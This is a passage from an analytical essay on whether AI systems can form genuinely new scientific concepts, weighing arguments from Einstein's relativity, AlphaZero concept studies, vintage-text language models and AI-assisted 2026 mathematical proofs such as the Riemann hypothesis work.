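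Conflicts between theories can guide the search for new concepts, as accurate data can. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly across any distance, while special relativity allows no influence to travel faster than light, so the two theories could not both be right. Zahavy accepts that an AI could flag such a conflict, much as it finds a bug in a program, but he says that finding the fault is different from choosing the right new axioms. That's true, but the jump then becomes a search through possible axioms, and the candidates can be checked. A new theory of gravity had to be consistent with special relativity and give Newton's law for weak gravity, and it could be tested against Mercury's orbit. The search may well be too hard for today's models, but Zahavy's single historical case does not show that it is impossible for them.

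He also considers the reply that Einstein was compressing theories instead of data, by looking for one short account of both inertia and gravity. He answers that the simplicity appeared only at the end. The theory grew more complicated along the way, so a system that always preferred the simpler option would have given up. This is a good argument against search that keeps only immediate improvements, and the robot had the same trouble with its coconut. The argument applies less to a system that can follow an unpromising idea for a long time before judging it.

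### Would a simulated lift help?

Zahavy argues that Einstein formed his new concept by imagining bodily sensations, and that a language model, which has no sensations, rearranges the words of physics without access to what they refer to. He therefore proposes combining language models with world models, networks that predict how a scene will change. He distinguishes video generators such as Google's Veo, which show an apple falling because apples in videos usually fall, from interactive models such as Genie, which let an agent act inside the scene. If a later version of Genie had consistent physics, an AI could cut the cable of a simulated lift and see what happened inside.

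It is doubtful that the jump needs sensation. Einstein combined facts about floors, weights and falling bodies that anyone could have read in a book, and he had never ridden in a lift through empty space. Mathematicians have formed concepts that nobody can feel, such as infinite sets of different sizes. Zahavy limits his remedy to the physical sciences and says mathematics would need a more abstract kind of simulation, but this weakens the claim that the missing ingredient is a body.

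A simulated lift would also leave out the boldest part of Einstein's idea. Newton's mechanics already implies that objects dropped in the accelerating lift behave as they do on Earth. Einstein went further and assumed that the equivalence holds for everything, including light. Suppose the lift is 3 metres wide and accelerates at 9.8 metres per second squared. Light crosses it in about 10⁻⁸ seconds, and in that time the floor gains on the light by

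½ × 9.8 × (10⁻⁸)² ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ metres

which is less than the width of a proton. If the equivalence is exact, gravity must bend light by the same tiny amount. No video shows this, so a world model trained on video would presumably let light travel straight through a room on Earth. To reach general relativity, the AI would have to trust the principle more than its own simulator. A world model might well suggest the question, but the decision to extend the principle to light would have to come from somewhere else.

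### Forming concepts from raw data

The "abstraction barrier" that Genewein and colleagues discuss comes from one of them, Alexander Lerchner. In his view, people divided the world into concepts such as mass, species and inflation, and models learn these concepts from human text. He thinks models can combine them in any number of ways but cannot go back to the raw data and derive different ones.

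An experiment on planetary orbits supports him. Zhang (2026) describes it in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*. The MIT computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and his colleagues gave a model many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws, to see whether it would arrive at the law of gravity. The model did learn something from the orbits, but it produced a different, incorrect law for each system, whereas Newton found a single law for all of them.

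AI for physics may increasingly produce good predictions without a general law. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) points out that human physics moved, broadly, from predicting patterns to laws such as Kepler's and then to theories built on principles. The most prominent AI work has moved in the opposite direction, from early systems that searched for explicit equations to more recent successes, such as AlphaFold and the weather model GraphCast, that predict very accurately without providing a clear theory. This shift partly reflects what developers have chosen to build, so it is weaker evidence of a barrier than the orbit experiment.

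AlphaZero is the best counterexample to the view that AI systems can only combine old concepts. It learned chess without any human games, so it had no human chess concepts to draw on. In 2023 Lisa Schut and colleagues, several of them at Google DeepMind, searched its network for concepts that strong human players lacked. The network computes long lists of numbers when it evaluates a position, and they treated a concept as a direction in the space of those numbers. Positions where the concept applies lie further along that direction.

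They proceeded in four steps:

1. They compared lines of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with worse lines that it had considered, and found directions that separated the two.
2. They kept a direction only if it was teachable. They trained another network on example positions for the concept and checked whether it then chose AlphaZero's moves more often in new positions.
3. They kept it only if it was novel, meaning that the patterns in AlphaZero's games accounted for it better than the patterns in games by top human players.
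4. Four leading grandmasters tried puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

All four did better on the new puzzles. The sample is small, and some of the gain may have come from getting used to AlphaZero's style. Still, because of the filters, this is good evidence that a neural network can form useful concepts that nobody gave it, and that people can learn them. If the abstraction barrier exists, it does not apply to all neural networks.

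AlphaZero had advantages that a model of the physical world lacks. It could play as many games as it needed, its data contained no noise, and the rules determined who had won. It also had to win from millions of different positions, so a pattern that held across all of them was worth learning. Mullainathan's model could fit each planetary system separately, so finding a single law was less useful. A language model, unlike either, begins with human concepts. The chess study can't show whether those concepts would help it form new ones, as they help a student, or keep it close to familiar ideas.

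### New words and the people who use them

The sociologist Harry Collins argues in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language* that LLMs lack something social, because human intelligence is located in groups rather than in individual brains. English, for example, exists in a society of English speakers, and no single speaker controls how it changes. Scientists likewise learn a specialism by immersing themselves in its conversation and practice, and when they find something unforeseen, they invent language for it together.

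Collins distinguishes closed problems from open ones. In a closed problem, scientists already agree on which things exist and what counts as data. He puts chess, mathematics and protein folding in this group and accepts that computers can make discoveries there that people cannot. Open science includes deciding what to look for and what to count as a result. In the 1980s, people said a program called BACON had rediscovered Kepler's laws of planetary motion. Collins objects that BACON found a pattern in data that already fitted the laws, while Kepler had to work from raw observations and decide what was signal and what was noise.

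This is a fair criticism of BACON, and of many later announcements in which people had prepared the data, but it doesn't show that a machine can't contribute new language. A language model can coin a word in a second, though it is difficult to have an idea that other people need a word for. Scientists could adopt a useful term from a machine much as they adopt one from a stranger's paper. Collins's argument does give a reason to expect poor results from a system that only reads publications, because much of what laboratory scientists know is never written down. A system that worked in the laboratory every day would be in a better position, and a large group of AI systems might develop a shared language of its own.

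Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes about AI alignment, would test AI systems by whether mathematicians adopt their concepts. He thinks "doing mathematics" is too broad a category, because proving something new is much more common than inventing a concept that other mathematicians find interesting. He would be surprised and alarmed if mathematicians began taking many concepts from the reasoning of language models and using them in further theory. But he adds that even this category may be too broad, and that such concepts might appear without being much of a step towards general intelligence.

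Adoption is a better standard than novelty because it shows that a concept was useful beyond the problem it came from. In the early 1830s Évariste Galois used what we now call groups to explain which equations can be solved by a formula, and groups later became basic to crystallography and particle physics. But adoption is slow. Galois's main work reached print only in 1846, fourteen years after his death. If mathematicians have not yet adopted many concepts from AI, that may only mean little time has passed.

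Some AI results are already borderline cases. In May 2026 an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. Zhang reports that Mullainathan called the result a true conceptual advance because the AI introduced some small new abstractions and did not simply search by brute force. Mullainathan added that the AI also combined ideas already in the mathematical literature, and that this was unlike Einstein's kind of breakthrough.

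### Was special relativity a recombination?

A common reply to these doubts is that human breakthroughs also recombine existing material. Einstein's 1905 special theory of relativity is a good test of this claim because so much of its material already existed. The first of its two postulates is that the laws of physics are the same for every observer moving at constant velocity, which Galileo had argued for in mechanics. The second is that light always travels at the same speed, which fits both Maxwell's equations for electromagnetism and an experiment in which Michelson and Morley failed to detect any effect of the Earth's motion on light.

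Even the central formula was in print. If one observer measures an event at time *t* and position *x*, then for a second observer moving at speed *v* the time is

t′ = (t − vx/c²) / √(1 − v²/c²)

The physicist Hendrik Lorentz had published this transformation by 1904. Suppose two lamps are one light-second (about 300,000 kilometres) apart and light up at the same moment according to someone standing beside the first. For a traveller moving from the first lamp towards the second at 60% of the speed of light, the second lamp lit up 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 seconds before the first.

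Earlier physicists did not believe that t′ described time. Henri Poincaré called it "fictitious time", according to Zahavy, whereas Einstein took it to be "time plain and simple". Einstein therefore had to give up the assumption that there is a single time for everyone. His interpretation also removed the need for the ether, the medium in which physicists had supposed that light travels.

The reply is right that the ingredients already existed, but Einstein still formed a new concept. Like Kekulé with benzene, he dropped a constraint that everyone else took for granted. By Boden's definition this was transformation, even though he added almost nothing to the mathematics. So whether someone has formed a new idea or only recombined old ones can't depend on whether the parts are new. If a language model ever does something similar, people will be able to find all the idea's parts in the training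 data, but this won't prove that the idea was a mere recombination.

Special relativity also shows why such a step might be hard for a language model. A model trained on text from 1904 would have learned to treat t′ as a mathematical convenience, so it would rarely suggest anything else. If it did, a checker that compared predictions with data could not have confirmed the suggestion, because Lorentz's theory with the ether and Einstein's without it gave the same predictions. Physicists came to prefer Einstein's version because it was simpler and led to further results.

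### The Einstein test

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a direct test of whether AI can form new concepts. Developers would train a model only on what people knew before 1905, give it the puzzling experimental results of the time, and see whether it came up with special relativity. According to Mentat's *The Einstein test*, he offered this test as a standard for AGI and said that current systems "clearly can't" meet it. He has also suggested a harder version with a cutoff of 1911 and general relativity as the goal.

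The test is useful because the examiners know the answer and the model's training data doesn't contain it. With a modern model, nobody can tell whether an apparent rediscovery was memorized. But the examiners have to choose which results to give the model, and if they choose with hindsight, they may reveal the part that was hardest to see in 1905. They also have to decide how close an answer must be to count as correct, and how many attempts to allow.

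Michael Hla, an independent researcher, has tried a small version of this. He trained GPT-1900, a model with 3.3 billion parameters and part of a project he called Machina Mirabilis, for about a month on roughly 22 billion words or word fragments of old text. He then gave it observations that had puzzled physicists, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. He even supplied the thought experiment about the lift, Zhang reports. According to Mentat, the model once concluded that light "must be composed of disconnected parts", which is close to the idea of light quanta. At other times it explained particles in terms of steam engines and rivers. Most attempts failed, and Hla judged that the near misses came from matching what sounded plausible, without physical understanding.

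Zahavy's theory does not explain this failure well. Hla gave the model the lift, the jump Zahavy thinks machines can't make, and the model still could not do the part Zahavy thinks machines can do. A simpler explanation is that the model was weak. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) gave several models trained on old text the same multiple-choice science questions from school exams. Most questions have four options, so guessing gets about 25% right.

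| Model | Cutoff | Parameters | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

GPT-1900 did no better than guessing on the harder questions, though some of them may involve science or wording from after 1900. A model at this level would not be expected to found a new physics even if language models can form new concepts, so its failure to do so is weak evidence that they can't.

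Luo and colleagues trained their own model, TypewriterLM, on 54 billion tokens (words or word fragments), mostly from digitised books in Harvard's library. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe training talkie, the largest of the three models, on 260 billion tokens from books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases, all supposedly from before 1931. They gave talkie and similar "vintage" models a few example programs in Python, a programming language invented decades after the cutoff, and asked them to write new ones. Every correct answer was either a single simple line or a small change to an example. In the best case, talkie saw a function that encoded a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. The vintage models did much worse than models trained on the web, but improved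 slowly with size.

Keeping later knowledge out of the training text is difficult. Old books carry modern library stamps, introductions and footnotes, and catalogue dates are sometimes wrong. Levine and colleagues wrote a filter for anachronisms, but talkie can still give some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations. The standard version of GPT-1900 was also trained on some text written after 1900, according to the page for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, a stricter version that Hla trained on filtered text and then on period physics. He has since made *GPT-1905*, which was trained on about 40 billion tokens of text ending just before special relativity.

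Teaching the models to hold a conversation can also introduce modern ideas. Levine and colleagues had a current Claude model grade talkie's replies, and they admit that this shaped its behaviour. Luo and colleagues were stricter, training TypewriterLM only on answers whose words appeared in a passage written before 1913, apart from a short list of words such as "the" and "this". To check this, they measured the probability the model assigned to descriptions of 2,344 historical events. The probability fell for events after the cutoff, while for a modern model, Llama-3.1-8B, it stayed fairly flat. This suggests that the cutoff mostly worked, but the training data could still contain a stray sentence about relativity, which might be enough to spoil the test.

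Larger models would make failure more informative, but old text is scarce and often badly scanned. Levine and colleagues found that training on ordinary machine transcriptions was only 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions, though simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. They estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. Such a model would be far behind those of late 2026, and an earlier cutoff would leave even less text. With today's training methods, it may be impossible to build a model that knows nothing after 1905 but is capable enough for its failure to mean much. However, if even a weak model found relativity without later text leaking into its training data, that would refute the claim that language models can't.

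### Making a modern model forget

Another approach is to remove a known discovery from a capable modern model and test whether the model can make it again. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) did this with famous computer science algorithms. They used "unlearning", further training that suppresses particular knowledge, and then asked the models to solve the original problem. The models failed to recover nearly half of the algorithms. Those they did recover tended to have a simple structure or core idea.

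Zhao and colleagues treat the success rate as a rough upper limit on what the models could invent, because some knowledge of the algorithm may survive unlearning. That is reasonable for the successes, but unlearning can also damage related knowledge that an inventor would need, making the models look less capable than they are. In another test, the researchers left the knowledge in place and only prevented the models from writing the algorithm's name. Success still dropped by 19% to 39%. A person who understood the method could manage without its name, so this drop is a clearer sign that the models were relying on memory.

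Disguising the problem is even simpler. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model with 20 billion parameters saw two competing proposals from an episode in science and was asked to pick the one that reinterpreted the existing picture. One pair set Einstein against Lorentz, and another set Dan Shechtman's quasicrystals, which have a symmetry that chemists had thought impossible, against Linus Pauling's view that they were ordinary crystals grown together. The model was right in 87% of 60 trials with the original names, but in 48% when neutral labels replaced them, which is no better than guessing. Relativity was the exception and stayed at 100%, because the expression √(1 − v²) is recognizable even when the symbols are renamed.

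Meaningful words must have helped the model in some way other than reminding it of the history. Two of the five episodes were invented, so the model can't have read about them, yet its score on these also fell from 83% to 25% when the names changed. This fairly small model depended heavily on familiar wording, much as GPT-4 did when researchers renamed the blocks in Blocksworld. Recognising a reinterpretation is also easier than producing one, so the result is discouraging for models of this size.

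### Guessing a hidden rule

Researchers can avoid relying on history by inventing a world with an unknown rule and asking a model to explain what it observes. *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire* (Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann, 2026) introduces a benchmark of this kind called Elenchos. It starts from a formal system such as the lambda calculus, a small language in which everything is a function. A second copy of the system may have one or more altered rules. The model has to decide whether anything has changed and, if so, which rules would explain the difference in behaviour.

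If a calculator answers 20 for 2 + 3 × 4, one comparison with the usual answer, 14, shows that something is different. But the calculator could be working from left to right, or it could always be doing addition first. Entering 2 × 3 + 4 would separate these explanations, since the first gives 10 and the second gives 14. Finding the cause therefore requires thinking of several possible rules and working out what each would predict.

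Mid-range to frontier models often recognized that a system had changed but struggled to identify the rule responsible. When several changes interacted, the models frequently found only some of them. Longer reasoning helped only modestly, though Steiglechner and colleagues call this finding preliminary.

Other tests of abduction have had similar results. *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models such as GPT and Llama generally did worse at proposing a premise that would explain a conclusion than at drawing a conclusion from premises. *Wiring the 'Why'* (2026), a survey that also tested a range of models, concludes that abductive reasoning in language models "remains at an early stage".

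These results suggest that Zahavy credited language models with too much ability and also demanded too much of them. In Elenchos the possible explanations are changes to known rules, so the task is closer to the doctor's diagnosis, which he thinks language models can manage, than to Einstein's jump. Models have difficulty even with this, but they recover some of the altered rules, so the test doesn't suggest that they are incapable of it in principle. They seem to become gradually less reliable as the number of possible explanations grows, and better training might reduce this problem. Even a perfect score would not show that a model can form a new concept, because the test's design fixes in advance what a rule can be.

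## What do the mathematical proofs of 2026 show about novelty?

An open problem in mathematics leaves more room for new ideas than a test like Elenchos. The axioms determine which proofs are valid, but nobody knows beforehand what a proof will look like, and anyone searching for one can define any concepts they like. In 2026 AI systems solved hundreds of open problems, a few of them famous. Unless someone has overlooked an old paper, each solution is new to humanity, and Lean has checked every step of the most important ones. It is harder to tell whether the systems formed new concepts or combined and extended old ones.

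### The main results

| Date in 2026 | Result | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| May 20 | Disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture | More pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart than Erdős thought possible |
| September 8 | Navier–Stokes equations, with an outside force | The equations for fluid flow can lead to infinite speed in a finite time |
| October 6 | OpenAI's mass release | Hundreds of results at once, including the quasi-Riemann hypothesis |
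| October | Refutation of the 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths hypotheses | Two standard computing problems have faster solutions than computer scientists had assumed |
| November 20 | Navier–Stokes equations, without an outside force | The speed can become infinite even if nothing pushes the fluid |
| November 20 | Riemann hypothesis | The prime numbers never stray far from their expected distribution |
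| November | VP ≠ VNP | The permanent of a matrix takes far more additions and multiplications to compute than its close relative, the determinant |

Sources disagree about the size of the October release. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, counts 706 significant results, while Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) counts 377. One source may be counting papers and the other the separate theorems in them. Neither number gives a success rate, which also requires the number of problems that OpenAI's model tried and failed to solve.

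Most of these results are hard to use as evidence about novelty, and only a few are understood well enough to examine. Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *oai-math-revised*, invited mathematicians to help revise OpenAI's write-ups because the write-ups can be hard to understand and can have incomplete citations. When citations are missing, a reader can't easily tell which steps came from earlier papers. It is also unclear what OpenAI's staff contributed. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the company has named no human authors on anything since the May result, and a spokesperson said one of the papers came from "everyone at OpenAI".

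### Points one unit apart

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. For seven points the answer is 12, achieved by the corners and centre of a regular hexagon with sides one unit long. For large numbers of points, he used a fine square grid. Suppose neighbouring grid points are one fifth of a unit apart. Two points are then one unit apart if they are five steps apart along a row or column, or three steps apart in one direction and four in the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². Every point well inside the grid therefore has 12 others exactly one unit away. Better-chosen spacings give each point more of these neighbours, but their number grows extremely slowly as the grid gets bigger. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, and in 2026 OpenAI's model found a counterexample.

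The Fields medallist Tim Gowers, quoted in Quanta Magazine, said the model had used "some highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans". But he added that nobody had credited the solution itself to a human, and he thought nobody should. This is the clearest case in which outside experts credit an AI with a solution of its own. One of them, Mullainathan, sees some small new abstractions in the solution.

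The result is also evidence against the idea that a model can only follow the majority of its sources. Most mathematicians believed Erdős's conjecture, so a system that followed the majority would have tried to prove it. In the October computer science results, a proof found by AI also showed that the 3SUM hypothesis was false. The hypothesis concerns finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, and computer scientists had used it as a starting assumption in many papers. However, someone can refute a popular belief with familiar tools and no new concepts.

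### Fluids that reach infinite speed

Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow obeying the Navier–Stokes equations can "blow up", meaning its speed becomes infinite in finite time. On September 8, according to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI announced that 10,000 autonomous agents had found such a flow. The agents ran on an unreleased model under the direction of the company's mathematicians, and Lean checked the proof. Understanding AI, the newsletter that published Williams's article, reported that OpenAI had spent millions on the problem.

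People had already laid some of the groundwork. Hours before the announcement, the New York University mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had posted about progress that he and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had made on the problem. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that the two were building on a research programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that rumours circulated among mathematicians about where OpenAI's proof had come from, and that the company denied all the allegations. The dispute matters for novelty as well as credit, because a system that starts from someone else's strategy has less to invent.

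OpenAI's proof allowed an outside force to push the fluid. On November 20 Buckmaster and Alpöge, relying heavily on AI, released a stronger proof without one. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, wrote that its general strategy was broadly clear and followed one of the paths that experts had expected. The path starts from a symmetry of the equations. If u(x, t) is the velocity of a possible flow at place x and time t, then so is

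λ u(λx, λ²t)

for any positive number λ. With λ = 2, this is a copy of the flow at half the size, moving twice as fast and going through its changes four times as quickly.

Now suppose a flow turns into its own half-size copy after one second. The copy does the same after a quarter of a second, the next after a sixteenth, and so on. All these infinitely many rounds are over within

1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3 seconds

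and the speed doubles in each, so it passes every limit. The plan was to build an approximate flow of this kind on a computer and then prove that an exact one lies close to it.

In Boden's terms this is exploration, because the approach was already known and the AI helped people carry it out, though doing so was hard enough that nobody had managed it before. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) reports that Buckmaster had called the September events "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", after the 1997 match in which a computer beat the world chess champion.

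### The quasi-Riemann hypothesis

The best-understood of the famous results is a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis that OpenAI included in its October release. Both hypotheses concern the zeta function, which for numbers *s* greater than 1 is

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend the zeta function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The function equals zero at infinitely many places where the real part lies between 0 and 1. These zeros determine how unevenly the primes are spread. A zero with real part β makes the number of primes up to *x* fluctuate by roughly x^β, so zeros with larger real parts allow larger fluctuations.

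In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all these zeros have real part ½. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is the weaker claim that no zero's real part exceeds some fixed number below 1. Until October 2026 nobody could rule out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1.

The weaker statement is very useful. If the fixed number were 0.9, the standard estimate of how many primes have up to 100 digits would be off by at most roughly 10⁹⁰, compared with roughly 10⁵⁰ under the full hypothesis. Both errors are tiny fractions of the total, which is about 4 × 10⁹⁷. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University told Quanta Magazine that the vast majority of the full hypothesis's consequences already follow from the weaker statement.

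Mathematicians had long expected that such a proof would need new concepts, but this one did not need them. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". The proof relied partly on techniques that he and Radziwiłł had pioneered.

Their best-known joint work, from 2021, is about cubic Gauss sums. For a prime *p* that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, the sum is found by adding *p* arrows of length one, where the angle of the *n*th arrow is n³/p of a full turn. The total always lies between −2√p and 2√p. In the nineteenth century Ernst Kummer noticed that it tends to be positive for small primes, and in 1978 Samuel Patterson conjectured how this bias fades as the primes grow. Assuming a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis, Dunn and Radziwiłł proved his conjecture by connecting the sums to automorphic forms, which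 are highly symmetric functions.

OpenAI's model connected their techniques and other established ideas to the zeros of the zeta function. The combination surprised even the people who had developed some of those ideas. Under the coarse division used in the AI debate, this is recombination, like Harvey's pump. According to Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford University, it was also AI's most significant achievement in mathematics up to then "by quite a margin".

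Sceptics can fairly say that the case contains no evidence of concept formation. But it weakens the next step in their argument, that a system limited to recombining existing concepts can't get far beyond what people know. Experts had thought this problem couldn't be solved with existing concepts, and they were wrong. They may be wrong about other problems too, in which case nobody knows how much a system could achieve by continually recombining existing concepts.

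Dunn's judgement could also change. He gave it within two weeks of the release, while number theorists were still working to understand the proof. If the hidden connection turns out to be useful elsewhere, mathematicians may name it and teach it as a concept of its own, even though, like special relativity, it is made of older parts.

### From a failed attempt to the Riemann hypothesis

Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes an earlier, failed attempt to prove the full Riemann hypothesis, in which a staff member asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the problem. Drawing on decades of earlier research, Claude instead raised the proven minimum share of zeros with real part ½ from 41.6% to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* said at the time that the hypothesis was no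 closer to a solution than it had been a week before.

Mathematicians understood this result quickly, and were evidently able to analyze the idea and improve on it. Two mathematicians at Anthropic checked the result and wrote a short note for experts. About three weeks after the announcement, Lamzouri presented it to a general mathematical audience in Bonn, in *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function*. He also wrote a new proof, which *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026) cites along with an October paper that raises the share to 67.35%.

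The full proof was released on November 20 as a four-page note and 17,374,215 lines of Lean, which Alpöge had written with Claude (Fukui, 2026, *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*). It covers the Riemann hypothesis and its generalisation to a family of related functions. Within a day, dozens of people had rebuilt it on their own machines and several independently written checkers had accepted it. The organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library then certified both the statement and the proof.

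This result owed more to a particular person than most. Quanta Magazine writes that, unlike other recent AI results, it seems to have required the expertise of the human guiding the model. Fukui explains that Alpöge set out to transfer a method that Sergei Stepanov had used in the 1960s to prove a version of the Riemann hypothesis for finite number systems. There the task is to bound the number N of solutions to an equation. Stepanov constructed a polynomial that equals zero at every solution, and does so *m* times over at each, as (x − 3)² does twice at x = 3. A polynomial of degree *d* has at most *d* zeros, counting repeats, so

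mN ≤ d, and therefore N ≤ d/m

Mathematicians test a polynomial for a repeated zero by taking its derivative. Whole numbers have no derivative, so Stepanov's trick had no obvious counterpart for ordinary primes.

The new proof replaces the repeated zeros with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one automorphic form into another. It uses about √*x* lifts to study primes up to about *x*. Alpöge chose the analogy and steered the work towards the right setting, and he says Claude proposed the length of the chain, which astonished him. If his account is right, an AI contributed an important idea that he, an expert, would not have had. But he works for the company that makes Claude, and few others can judge the idea yet. One expert told Quanta Magazine that the note reads as if an insane person had written it, and that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously.

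### How the proof works, and where the explanations stop

Readers of the code have worked out its overall plan. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) maps it in 14 components and describes one hard estimate followed by two well-understood steps. The central quantity compares a weighted count of primes with its expected value:

G(y) = Σ Λ(n) (y/n − 1) − y log y + (1 + γ) y

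The sum runs over whole numbers *n* up to *y*. Λ(n) is log *p* if *n* is a power of a prime *p*, and 0 otherwise, and γ is a constant of about 0.577. The argument then goes as follows:

1. For suitable combinations of sums like G, the proof establishes a ceiling of about x^(½+9ε), where ε can be as small as one likes. The ceiling holds at every point of certain stretches of the number line, each running from some Y to Y^(3/2), and such stretches occur at arbitrarily large Y.
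2. A zero with real part 0.7 would add a wave to G whose height is roughly y^0.7. At y = 10²⁰ that is about 10¹⁴, while a ceiling of y^0.55 is only 10¹¹. The wave rises as far as it falls, so a ceiling without a floor is enough to rule it out, once the proof has shown that other waves can't hide it.
3. The zeros come in mirror pairs around ½, so a zero at 0.3 would have a partner at 0.7. Since none lies to the right of ½, none lies to the left either.

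Any important new concept is therefore most likely to be in the first step, which nobody has yet explained in full. By early December, mathematicians had extracted the proof's plan but not its main idea. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), a 265-page working guide written with the help of three AI systems, derives the Riemann hypothesis from the main estimate. However, it reduces that estimate to thirteen further hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. On December 1, Jack Thorne explained the proof to hundreds of mathematicians in Cambridge, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. The next day, Holtz (2026) published a much shorter derivation, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, and stated that it does not derive the arithmetic bound on which everything rests.

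The length of the original is less of an obstacle than it looked. Jay (2026), in the Chinese-language article *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the code. The rest builds the tools the argument needs, many of them established theories that nobody had yet written in Lean. On November 25, Luke Sernau, some colleagues at Anthropic and Claude released a rewritten version of about 76,000 lines.

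Jay estimated that this corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics, assuming the original corresponded to 250,000. Alpöge later admitted that that page count was a joke and the true figure was about 60,000 (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). This lowers Jay's estimate to about 300 pages, which a determined specialist could read.

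A proof's length is also a poor measure of its novelty. Fukui mentions that in September Claude wrote a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, producing more than thirteen million lines in eleven days. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in the 1990s, so Claude's proof established nothing that mathematicians did not already accept.

### What an undigested proof can show

A Lean proof settles whether a theorem is true. Mathematicians have proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true", and all of these now hold without that assumption (Yates, 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). The code also records which earlier theorems and definitions each step depends on, so a reader can tell that a proof combines, say, automorphic forms with the theory of Galois representations before anyone understands why the combination works.

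The code alone can't show whether the proof contains a new concept, because Lean treats a convenient abbreviation the same way as a definition as fruitful as Galois's groups. An important concept could be in the 76,000 lines under a meaningless name. Schut and colleagues faced a similar problem when they searched AlphaZero's network for chess concepts, and they tested whether each concept was teachable and new. Mathematicians will have to make a similar judgment by reading the proof. So far they have found no new kind of mathematics in it, but this is weak evidence that there is none, because they have hardly begun on the hardest part.

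Counting connections between fields is quicker but inconclusive. Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* compares five proofs written in Lean, two found with AI and three by people. He sorted their steps into 35 fields of mathematics and calculated how many fields each proof effectively covers. A proof split evenly between two fields scores 2, and one mostly in a single field scores a little over 1. The Riemann proof scored highest, at 12, and had the largest share of links between different fields, at 29%.

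This fits the view that AI proofs range unusually widely. But Zador, who warns that he is not a mathematician, sorted whole files automatically, using the names of the files and of the results in them. His measure also treats a link found in every textbook the same as one nobody had thought of. Five proofs are too few to separate the effect of AI from the effect of the problem.

Zador compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue's brute-force search of chess positions, arguing that every theorem already follows from the axioms and the difficulty is in finding a path. That is also true of every human proof. Alpöge and Claude don't appear to have searched blindly either, since they followed an analogy with Stepanov's method for weeks. Yates makes a better comparison when he calls the proof a possible "Move 37 moment" for mathematics, after AlphaGo's surprising but legal move.

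The mathematician Henry Cohn distinguishes answers from understanding. The Lean proof answers Riemann's question, but understanding would mean knowing why the zeros lie where they do, well enough to use the reason on another problem. In late November, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*).

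In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede go further and argue that proofs should be intelligible and give people insight, which these do not. That is a reasonable account of what mathematicians want, but "empty" is too strong for a result that makes hundreds of conditional theorems unconditional. A proof that is unintelligible at first may also become intelligible later. On October 6, the quasi-Riemann proof provided only an answer, but by October 19 experts understood enough of it to say what kind of ideas it combined.

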